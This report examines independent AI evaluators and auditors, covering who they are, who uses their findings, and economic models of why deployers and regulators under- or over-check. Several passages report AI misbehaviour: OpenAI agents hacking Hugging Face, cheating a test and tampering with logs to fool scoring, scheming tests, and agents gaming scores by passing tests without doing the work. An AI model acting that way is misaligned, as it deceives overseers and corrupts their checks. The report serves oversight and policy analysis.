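# Independent AI evaluators and auditors: how much influence they have and what shapes their incentives

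## What do independent AI evaluators do, and who relies on them?

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI systems or review the safety evidence of developers, the companies that train AI models. They work mostly on models from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer knows far more about its model than anyone else and earns money by releasing it, so outsiders have limited reason to trust its safety claims. Some of what the developer knows would help criminals or competitors if published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing such material to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

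People in the field use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the most careful definitions. Evaluation is any measurement or analysis of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. An audit systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and ends in an assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. All auditors therefore evaluate or verify something, but many evaluators do not conduct audits.

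### Four kinds of work

In most outside work, a tester gives a model tasks or tries to trick it, and records what it does. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as write a working cyberattack, and others measure what it tends to do when it has the chance. In July 2026 Apollo Research, a group that specialises in deception by AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, its staff looked for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. They compared the model with earlier OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Bad results from such tests are more informative than good ones because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

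A reviewer of a safety report checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, found that argument weak. Part of the evidence came from a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about risk, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release.

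Independent evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reported that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating on the test they were taking, and they spent days trying to fool the scoring system, in part by tampering with logs. A full investigation would also have to establish whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks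 this could take weeks or months.

Auditing a company is the most ambitious of these jobs and the least developed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides it into audits of governance (how the company manages risk), security (whether, for example, an intruder could steal the model) and the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, but they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The nearest thing to a company-wide audit began a month later, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

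People dispute whether this should be called auditing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the word is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against accepted rules, but Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra seems right about this, and it limits what an "audit" can mean for now. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to run a certain test, but whether passing the test makes the model safe is still a research question.

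### Who the evaluators are

Nonprofit research groups do much of the best-known work on the most capable models. METR studies how far models can act without human help and whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues listed as a non-profit alongside METR, focuses on deception, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. These groups are small and recruit from the same narrow pool of researchers as the developers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the companies. This has opened the field to other candidates.

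Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release with the developers' cooperation. Researchers disagree about how much of this work governments should do. Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes in fields such as aviation and nuclear security. They concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, those that require looking inside the model, and could leave most other work to private firms under public oversight. They described who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure how well it works. Brundage and colleagues would leave more to private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists in such a fast-moving field.

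Commercial testers and rankers form a more mixed group. Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well a system's safeguards withstand people who try to break them. Artificial Analysis ranks models by ability, speed and price for people choosing between them. Rankers can usually work with the access any paying customer has, so they don't need developers' permission and can cover many models. But they learn little about how a company trained a model or uses it internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is harder to classify as an evaluator or a supplier. It has agreed to assess training at OpenAI, but the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

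General assurance and consulting firms also evaluate AI, mostly for organisations that use it. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Accenture, a consulting firm, will work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Smaller specialists include BABL AI, A-LIGN and Humane Intelligence, whose staff say in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that their field has no common rules. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, has to work out with every client what "good" means before testing can start. Shea Brown of BABL AI feels sorry for clients because they have no way of telling which firms can do the job.

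The field began with informal favours from developers. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions of the model but not the final one. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since that launch. By late 2024 it was also recruiting outsiders to attack its systems, commissioning specialist assessments and funding independent research, as one of its managers, Lama Ahmad, told a workshop recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers, OpenAI named the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, according to METR's list of publications. The four-company exercise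 followed in February 2026 and the Hugging Face investigation in August. In September Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. By October six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo is assigning a team of six for four months.

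### Who uses the findings

The same finding can reach several parties, each with a different decision to make.

| Party | Its decision | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release, restrict, repair or retrain a model | Which faults its own staff missed |
| Deployer (an organisation that puts AI to use) | Whether to buy a system, and for which tasks | Whether the seller's claims hold for those tasks |
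| Regulator | Whether to permit or prohibit a system, or act against a company | Whether the company obeys the law and keeps its commitments |
| Insurer | Whether to cover AI-related losses, and at what price | How likely and how large the losses are |
| Court | Whether a company took reasonable care | What the company knew and did before the harm |
| Members of the public | Whether to use a product, and which policies to support | Whether the company's account is true |

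Developers use evaluators' work most directly. Tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Few deployers could investigate a leading model themselves, and Brundage and colleagues hope that a shared audit would save each of them from having to try. But evaluators often test for something other than what a deployer needs to know. Chowdhury's example in Fathom's article is an AI agent that judges whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid. No ready-made test covers that job. An insurance company that knew the underlying model rarely deceives people would still know almost nothing about whether the agent judges these challenges correctly.

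Insurers have little data on past AI failures to use in setting prices, and some exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the missing data, so that a business building on an audited model could get better terms. They cite a proposed underwriting standard from AIUC, a company that specialises in insuring AI.

Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help in court. Nobody yet knows what standard of care a judge will apply to a company that deploys advanced AI, and an audit would let the company show that it had followed a recognised practice before anything went wrong. Fathom says deployers cannot yet rely on evaluations in their defence, because no one has settled whether the evaluator, the deployer or the developer is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later does harm. The two positions are compatible, since Brundage and colleagues are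 describing a mature system rather than the current one. Courts and insurers may come to use evaluations, but for now they mostly do not.

### The power to inform and the power to decide

Developers, buyers, officials and judges make all the decisions in the table. Most evaluators cannot block a release, cancel a purchase or prohibit anything, but the information they provide can change what these decision-makers believe.

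In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR asked people not to say that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had done that work under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the companies had not formally committed to considering its findings when they decided on deployment. Evaluators now see and publish much more, but companies still decide whether to deploy their models. A White House official told Curi in September 2026 that companies worried about the danger had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

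Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about decision-making power, since a bank supervisor reports to an agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what its agreement with Anthropic allows. Gyges also argues that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but this does not follow, because an organisation with no authority of its own can still matter a great deal if regulators, customers or the developer's own managers act on what it tells them.

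Stein and colleagues recommend that developers state beforehand what they will do if an audit produces a particular result. If the commitment is firm, an evaluator who reports that a model has crossed a threshold comes close to deciding what the developer does. How firm the commitment is therefore matters as much as the finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though Anthropic remained free to disagree.

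Influence, then, is the change that an evaluator's finding makes in the probability of a decision. For a finding $f$ and a decision $D$, such as releasing a model,

$$\text{influence of } f \text{ on } D = P(D \mid f) - P(D \mid \text{no } f).$$

Suppose a developer would release a model with probability 90%, and an unfavourable finding lowers this to 60%. The finding's influence on the release is minus 30 percentage points. If the same finding raises from 2% to 5% the probability that a regulator bans the model, its influence on the ban is 3 points. An evaluator's influence therefore varies by decision-maker. It is hard to measure because the probability of a decision without the finding is hard to observe. A developer that delays a release after a bad report may have been about to delay it anyway, in which case the report had no influence on the delay. This measure also excludes the effect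 of expecting a review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company may strengthen its safeguards when it expects an outside reviewer.

An evaluator's influence depends on how many people act on its findings, so one that is right 60% of the time can have more influence than one that is right 95% of the time if more buyers follow its rankings. That influence does good only when the findings are accurate enough to lead decision-makers to better choices than they would have made alone.

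An evaluator's fame is also a poor guide to its influence. The tests of GPT-4 became some of the best-known work in the field, but the testers had never seen the final model and OpenAI had not formally agreed to consider their results. A little-known firm that reports privately to the managers who approve a release could easily change more decisions.

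## Why do deployers and regulators check AI systems too little themselves?

Outside evaluators would matter less if deployers and regulators tested AI systems thoroughly themselves. A standard economic reason to doubt that they will is free-riding. When one company's testing helps everyone who uses the same system, each company would rather leave the work to others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies this argument to companies that deploy AI agents. Free-riding is only part of the explanation, though, and under some conditions companies may check too much.

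### Shared benefits and private costs

Suppose a hospital develops a test for a common error in an AI system that summarises patients' records. Other hospitals with the same system can copy the test, but the first hospital paid for it. Catalini and colleagues think the benefits of checking spread to others in this way through tools, precedents and knowledge about safety.

Their model contains a very large number of deployers. Each chooses an amount of checking effort, $v$, at a cost $\kappa(v)$, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. A deployer adds effort until the next unit would cost as much as it is worth to that deployer:

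$$\kappa'(v) = \vartheta\,(1-\tau)\,L\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial V}$$

The left side is the marginal cost of effort. On the right:

- $L$ is the amount of work that AI agents do.
- $\tau$ measures how well the agents do what people intended, from 0 to 1, so $1-\tau$ is the remaining misalignment.
- $V$ is the total checking effort of all deployers.
- $s$ is the share of AI work that people can reliably check at a price they will pay, and $\partial s/\partial V$ is how fast that share grows as total effort rises.
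- $\vartheta$ is the fraction of the harm to society that the deployer itself bears.

The harm from unchecked work is $(1-\tau)(1-s)L$. If agents do $L = 100$ units of work, $\tau$ is 0.9 and people can check a share $s$ of 60%, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 units. Raising the checkable share to 70% cuts the harm to 3 units. One more unit of checking effort $V$ prevents $(1-\tau)L\,\partial s/\partial V$ of harm, but a deployer counts only the fraction $\vartheta$ of that. Someone choosing for society as a whole would count all of it and choose more effort.

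Suppose that checking effort $v$ costs $v^2/2$, so its marginal cost is $v$, and that each unit of effort prevents harm worth 1. The best level of effort for society is then 1, but a deployer that bears 20% of the harm stops at 0.2. The net benefit per deployer is then 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, which is 36% of the 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 that society would get at the best level. If deployers bore half of the harm, they would choose 0.5 and society would get 75% of the possible gain. Liability or insurance could therefore help a great deal even if others still bore much of the harm.

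The condition doesn't strictly follow from the set-up, because each deployer in a continuum is infinitely small and can't change the total, $V$. A deployer that cared only about reducing the harm would make no effort, whatever the value of $\vartheta$. The condition makes more sense as a reduced form, a shorthand for the outcome of a more detailed model. One such model has five equal companies that share all the benefits of checking equally. Each unit of effort prevents harm worth 1, and 0.2 of that benefit goes to the company that made the effort, so each company chooses an effort of 0.2. With a hundred companies, each would choose 0.01. On this reading, $\vartheta$ depends on how many companies use a system as well as on what the law makes them pay for.

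The symbol $\vartheta$ also combines two problems that need different remedies. Some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the hospital's patients, and some of the know-how goes to other deployers. A law that made the hospital pay for every injury would give it full reason to catch its own system's errors. But the hospital would still have no reason to help other hospitals, and it might keep its tests secret, so that others had to repeat the work.

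Free-riding should therefore be strongest for faults in a model that many companies use. It explains much less about why companies skip tests of a particular use. Rumman Chowdhury gives the example of an AI agent that judges challenges to insurance decisions. An insurer that doesn't test its agent can't expect anyone else to do it. If insurers skip the test anyway, the reason must be what it costs them and what they gain from it.

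### What a deployer will pay for

Catalini and colleagues model this private decision too. The cost of checking a task is $wt/S$, where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t$ is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and $S$ is the checker's experience. For a chatbot's answer, $t$ can be seconds, while for a company's strategy it may be years. A deployer sets a budget and checks only the tasks that cost less than that to check. It can still hand the other tasks to AI if that is cheaper than paying a person.

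The deployer decides how much to spend on checking by comparing the cost of more checks with the losses they would prevent. It spends more if it would have to pay for failures or if it uses AI on a large scale, and less if the AI is well aligned. A fall in checking may therefore be a sensible response to more reliable models rather than a sign of neglect.

Companies have less incentive to check AI work carefully if customers can't tell whether it was checked. Those customers won't pay extra for checked work, so the companies that check lose business to cheaper rivals. Economists call this a market for lemons, after bad used cars that buyers can't spot.

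Checking may also become more expensive as AI takes over routine work, because people learn to spot errors by doing that work. In the model, experience eventually settles at the sum of routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI halves the routine work and nobody provides simulated practice, experience eventually halves and, at a constant wage, the cost of checking doubles. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and how quickly it comes true depends on how much of the lost practice simulations can replace.

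Deployers can save money by using one AI system to check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its tasks wrong. A checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves 1% of tasks wrong. If the checker is so similar to the first system that it misses 80% of them, 8% of tasks remain wrong, and the deployer may believe it has solved the problem.

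### Why employees accept unchecked work

Within a company, it is usually employees who decide whether to check AI output, and they don't bear all the consequences. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. If the AI succeeds with probability $p_a$, the worker succeeds with probability $p_w$, and checking effort $e$ catches an error with probability $\varphi(e)$, then AI work with checking succeeds with probability

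$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\varphi(e)\,p_w.$$

In the main numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Suppose the task takes a worker 2 units of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Giving the task to the AI saves the worker those 2 units but reduces the expected value of the result by 14 × 0.1 = 1.4, so a worker who judges the AI's accuracy correctly still gains 0.6 by delegating. The employer loses 26 × 0.1 = 2.6 from the lower success rate. It gives the worker's effort a weight of 30% in its own payoff, so it gains 0.6 from the saved effort and has a net loss of 2.

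A better AI can make this worse. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same worker would lose 14 × 0.15 = 2.1 in success by giving it the task and save only 2, so the worker would do the task by hand and be right 75% of the time. Once the AI improves to 65%, the worker hands over everything, and the share of work done correctly falls from 75% to 65%. This loss disappears once the AI is at least as good as the worker, as it already is on many tasks, although the employer may still want more checking than it gets.

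The switch is abrupt because a worker's gain from handing over a task doesn't depend on how many they have already handed over. With the 65% AI, a worker who can't spot errors and for whom the burden of a task is 1.3 does everything by hand, while a similar colleague with a burden of 1.5 hands over everything. Managers may therefore get little warning before careful work stops. Huang and colleagues find that the change becomes gradual if delegation gets more burdensome the more a worker relies on it, but the conflict of interest remains.

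Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to real data, using one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15, taking about a third less time than without it. If the model is right, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors despite spending most of the assisted time on checking. That would make limited ability to spot errors a bigger problem than lack of effort. But the two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test of their theory.

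### When owners check too much

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, shows that companies don't always check too little. In the model, companies give AI agents computing capacity. An agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to raising a score that the company doesn't care about. For example, it might find a way to pass a test of its code without writing the software the company wanted. Companies can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less rewarding.

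Diversion cuts the owner's profit, so owners have a reason to check even if no law requires it. Pinter finds that they buy too much checking when diversion harms nobody else. When all companies check more, their agents do more useful work, so the companies want more employees to work alongside the AI, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which leads the agents to divert more and undoes part of the gain. Each owner ignores its own small effect on wages and so expects more from checking than it will get. The higher wages are wasteful only because they lead to more diversion; otherwise they would just move money from owners to workers.

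The result can change if one company's problem can become everyone's. Pinter allows for a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output, with probability

$$q = 1 - e^{-\xi X},$$

where $X$ is total diversion and $\xi$ is how strongly diversion raises the risk. One way to think of $\xi$ is as the rate of incidents per unit of diversion multiplied by the chance that an incident spreads. An incident could spread if, say, many companies relied on the same software service and one company's agent disrupted it. An owner who checks more then protects other companies too, but gets no reward for doing so. A lower risk also makes useful work more attractive to every agent. If $\xi$ is zero, owners check too much. If it is positive, they may check too much or too little, depending on whether the benefits of lower risk outweigh the wage effect.

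Nobody has measured $\xi$. Pinter collected twelve sets of rough guesses from four language models about a population of software companies. The central values were a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss over a year, with people keeping 80% to 90% of their income if one occurred. With these guesses, Pinter's welfare formula gives too little checking in eleven cases and very slightly too much in the twelfth. The guesses could all be badly wrong, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a small common risk can outweigh the wage effect.

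Pinter disagrees with Catalini and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Pinter assumes that checks produce no tools or knowledge that other companies can use, and adding such benefits would shift the result towards too little checking. Catalini and colleagues leave out the effect of wages on the agents. For an AI agent that only wastes its owner's computing power, I expect Pinter's result without common risk to be the better guide, and owners need little encouragement to check. Agents that can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, are closer to the case that worries Catalini and colleagues.

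Pinter also finds that when there is a common risk, moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes people better off, even where adding checking without reducing capacity would not. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output holds steady while diversion and risk fall. Companies may therefore have the wrong balance between AI and checking even if they already spend enough on checking for the amount of AI they own.

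### What deployers know about their own systems

A deployer that wants to check its AI may find that it never collected the necessary data. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both find it 94% accurate. The first introduced it at random, so it can compare results with and without the AI, and it records every case in which a clinician overruled the system. The second let clinicians use it as they liked and kept no such records. Only the first can tell whether the system improved care, and the second can't reconstruct the comparison later.

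Srivastava and Sah add that companies often split the evidence between departments. One team watches for risks, another monitors technical performance and a third measures business results, so nobody sees all of it. They propose that a company decide in advance how confident it must be to deploy a system, and deploy it only if the evidence reaches that level. Their argument is conceptual. It gives good reasons to expect too little checking, but it doesn't establish how many real deployers resemble the second hospital.

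### What governments can check

The British government has built much more capacity to check AI systems than the American one. The UK AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had $11.0 million, which NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, planned to raise to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte at a hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

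These budgets are small compared with private spending. Anthropic and Accenture's planned joint evaluation work should cost each company at least $200 million a year, about seven times what NIST wanted for the American centre. But the US government can do more than the centre's budget suggests. According to the Office of Senator Budd (2026), President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI also gave instructions to the Treasury and the National Security Agency.

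Competition for experts reduces how much checking a small budget can buy. In one variant of their model, Catalini and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that experts' pay rises faster than their experience. Suppose an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time for a check but earns eight times as much per hour. The check then costs twice as much. In their main model, by contrast, experience makes checking cheaper. If pay does rise faster than experience, the most experienced checkers will go to companies that can lose a lot of money from a failure, and governments will struggle to match those companies' offers.

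The American centre has problems besides money. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to work under Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

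The end of publication may matter more than the small budget. Unpublished tests can still inform the government's own decisions, but deployers and foreign governments can't learn from them, and that shared benefit is what makes public testing worth paying for. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports of an order to stop publishing. Some testing material still reaches the public through private partners. In October, Scale AI, a data and testing company, published a benchmark it had made with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way for government agencies to judge the risk from AI models in chemistry.

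A firmer legal basis might help the centre. In June 2026 a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that this would protect the centre from political pressure and help it attract talent. But it would not necessarily let the centre demand access to models, and the White House has favoured voluntary standards. Access still depends on developers' cooperation, and a larger staff is of limited use if developers can decide which models to show it.

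Governments may also have goals that compete with checking. NIST said its planned increase would promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", along with faster innovation and wider use of American AI. Catalini and colleagues use a simple model of two rival countries that each care about how far ahead they are. If safety work slows progress, a country that does more of it falls behind unless its rival does the same, so both do too little. A government in that position may be reluctant to look for reasons to delay its own companies' models.

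Governments can free-ride on each other just as companies can. People in many countries use the same few models, so when British testers find a fault and the developer fixes it, users elsewhere benefit without paying. In the earlier example, a country that received 3% of the worldwide benefit would choose an effort of 0.03 where 1 would be best. But budgets don't fit this pattern well. The United States has far more people than Britain and is home to most of the leading developers, yet its testing centre has much less money. Testing may be worth the money to Britain even if other countries use its findings for free, because Britain also gains expertise and influence over developers that it doesn't have to share. UK AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, offers recruits the chance to shape AI development and government action,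 and describes the institute as the largest and best-funded team of its kind.

A small country can sensibly rely on a foreign institute, since repeating the same tests would waste the time of scarce experts. The risk is that the institute works for its own government. A country that relied on the American centre's published findings would have lost that source in 2026 and needed its own testers or a private evaluator to replace it.

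## How does an adviser gain influence when decision-makers do not check?

A regulator that has not tested an AI model must either follow someone who has or rely on what it already believes. Economists have studied this problem mostly by looking at bosses and their subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's board has the right to reject a manager's plans, but it may approve nearly all of them because the manager knows much more about them.

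### Who really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a decision-maker can choose one of several projects or none. An adviser investigates the projects and recommends one. The projects all look the same at first, and some are so bad that neither side would choose a project at random. The decision-maker learns what every project is worth with probability $E$ and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser learns what they are worth with probability $e$.

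A decision-maker that knows what the projects are worth picks its own favourite. One that knows nothing accepts the recommendation, because the adviser's favourite is worth something to it on average and a blind choice could be a disaster. The adviser therefore gets its way when it knows the answer and the decision-maker doesn't:

$$\text{real authority} = (1-E)\,e$$

If an adviser finds the answer 80% of the time and the decision-maker finds it 60% of the time, the adviser's real authority, meaning how often it settles the decision, is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the decision-maker cuts back its research and finds the answer only 10% of the time, the adviser's real authority rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although the adviser is no more competent and has no new powers. Real authority differs from influence as defined earlier, which is how much one finding changes a decision's probability.

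*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision. An evaluator has some of this power when it decides which dangers to test for, since a regulator is unlikely to act on a danger that nobody examined.

The right to refuse still gives an uninformed decision-maker some leverage. Aghion and Tirole point out that a decision-maker who would be seriously harmed by one of the projects can withhold approval until the adviser produces evidence that rules that project out. This works only if the decision-maker can verify the evidence, which a regulator may be able to do by reading the logs of a difficult test that it can't run itself.

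### Why trust reduces checking

The decision-maker chooses how hard to look for the answer itself. Let $B$ be the value of its favourite project and $\alpha$ the fraction of $B$ that it gets, on average, from the adviser's favourite. The closer the two sides' interests, the closer $\alpha$ is to 1. If checking costs $g(E)$, the decision-maker's expected payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

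Raising $E$ by a small amount makes the decision-maker more likely to get $B$, but it gives up the $e\alpha B$ that it would have got by following the adviser. It stops when the difference equals the marginal cost:

$$B(1-\alpha e) = g'(E)$$

With $B=1$ and $g=E^2/2$, the marginal cost of checking is $E$, so $E = 1-\alpha e$. For an adviser who finds the answer 80% of the time, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives $E$ = 0.6 and real authority of 0.32. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 lowers $E$ to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and raises the adviser's real authority to 0.58, because a decision-maker who trusts the adviser more checks less.

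The adviser's real authority depends on how closely the decision-maker thinks their interests agree. If the decision-maker believes that $\alpha$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, the adviser has the same real authority, 0.58, as one whose $\alpha$ really is 0.9. The mistake lowers the decision-maker's payoff surprisingly little, from 0.58 to 0.53. But the model assumes that the adviser's preferred option is always worth something to the decision-maker, and misplaced trust would lower the payoff far more if the adviser sometimes recommended something harmful.

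A decision-maker with many advisers has less time to check each of them. Suppose a regulator with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 oversees four evaluators on separate matters, and the burden of checking depends on its total effort across all four. It finds the answer in each matter 15% of the time, compared with 60% if it oversaw one evaluator, and each evaluator's real authority rises from 0.32 to 0.68. An adviser's authority can also rise when it has several decision-makers, because each may leave the checking to the others.

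Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a decision-maker that can delay a project while it investigates, but the project will become obsolete at a known date. Suppose the decision-maker has a 10% chance of finding the best option in the first week. It loses a fraction $\alpha$ of a week's benefit by delaying for that week, and finding the best option would gain it $1-\alpha$ of a week's benefit in each remaining week. Ignoring interest, it should investigate only if the project will last more than ten weeks when $\alpha$ is 0.5, or more than ninety when $\alpha$ is 0.9. Few AI models stay at the frontier for ninety weeks, so a regulator that trusted its evaluator enough for $\alpha$ to be 0.9 would have little reason to delay a release for its own tests.

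### How the adviser responds

So far the adviser's effort has stayed fixed, but the adviser chooses it too. If $b$ is what the adviser gains when its own favourite wins and $g_A(e)$ is the cost of its effort, it chooses $e$ so that

$$(1-E)\,b = g_A'(e).$$

An adviser therefore works harder when the decision-maker is less likely to overrule it. Better advice in turn reduces checking, so the two effects reinforce each other. For example, suppose checking costs $E^2$, the adviser's effort costs $e^2/2$, and $B$ and $b$ are both 1. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the adviser finds the answer 67% of the time, the decision-maker finds it 33% of the time, and the adviser's real authority is 0.44. If $\alpha$ rose to 0.9 and the adviser worked no harder, its authority would rise to 0.53. But the adviser does work harder, which leads the decision-maker to check even less, and the adviser's authority rises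 to 0.83.

The decision-maker may even gain by promising not to check. In the example with an $\alpha$ of 0.5, its payoff is 0.44 when it is free to check. If it could commit to never checking, the adviser would find the answer every time, and the decision-maker would get 0.5. The promise has to be binding because the decision-maker would otherwise be tempted to check once the adviser had done the work.

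This conclusion is a strange one to apply to AI evaluators, and Aghion and Tirole explain when it fails. Their model assumes that nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When both sides know what bad behaviour looks like, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. Evaluators face both situations. A regulator that reruns a sample of an evaluator's tests is looking for known faults, such as sloppy scoring, and should get more careful work. But a regulator that reaches its own conclusion regardless of what the evaluator found gives the evaluator less reason to search for unfamiliar dangers.

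People also don't behave quite as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. In an experiment reported in *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants could keep the right to decide or hand it over, and they often kept it when handing it over would have paid better. Those in control put in too much effort, and many subordinates put in too little. Officials who like being in charge may therefore check more than the model implies, at least while they have the time and staff.

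An adviser can also make checking harder by withholding preliminary information that would make the decision-maker's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes the decision-maker more likely to find the option it likes best, which gives the adviser a fraction $\beta$ of $b$. But sharing also reduces the adviser's chance of having its way and getting all of $b$, and that chance is worth $e$ times $b$. The adviser therefore shares only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$. An adviser that finds the answer 80% of the time ($e = 0.8$) would share if $\beta$ were 0.9 and keep quiet if it were 0.5. A skilled evaluator that disagrees with a regulator's aims thus has a reason to keep its methods and raw data to itself.

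### When an alarm changes a decision

Aghion and Tirole's ignorant decision-maker has no opinion about which project is best. A regulator deciding whether to block a model usually has some opinion, so an evaluator must give it enough evidence to change its mind.

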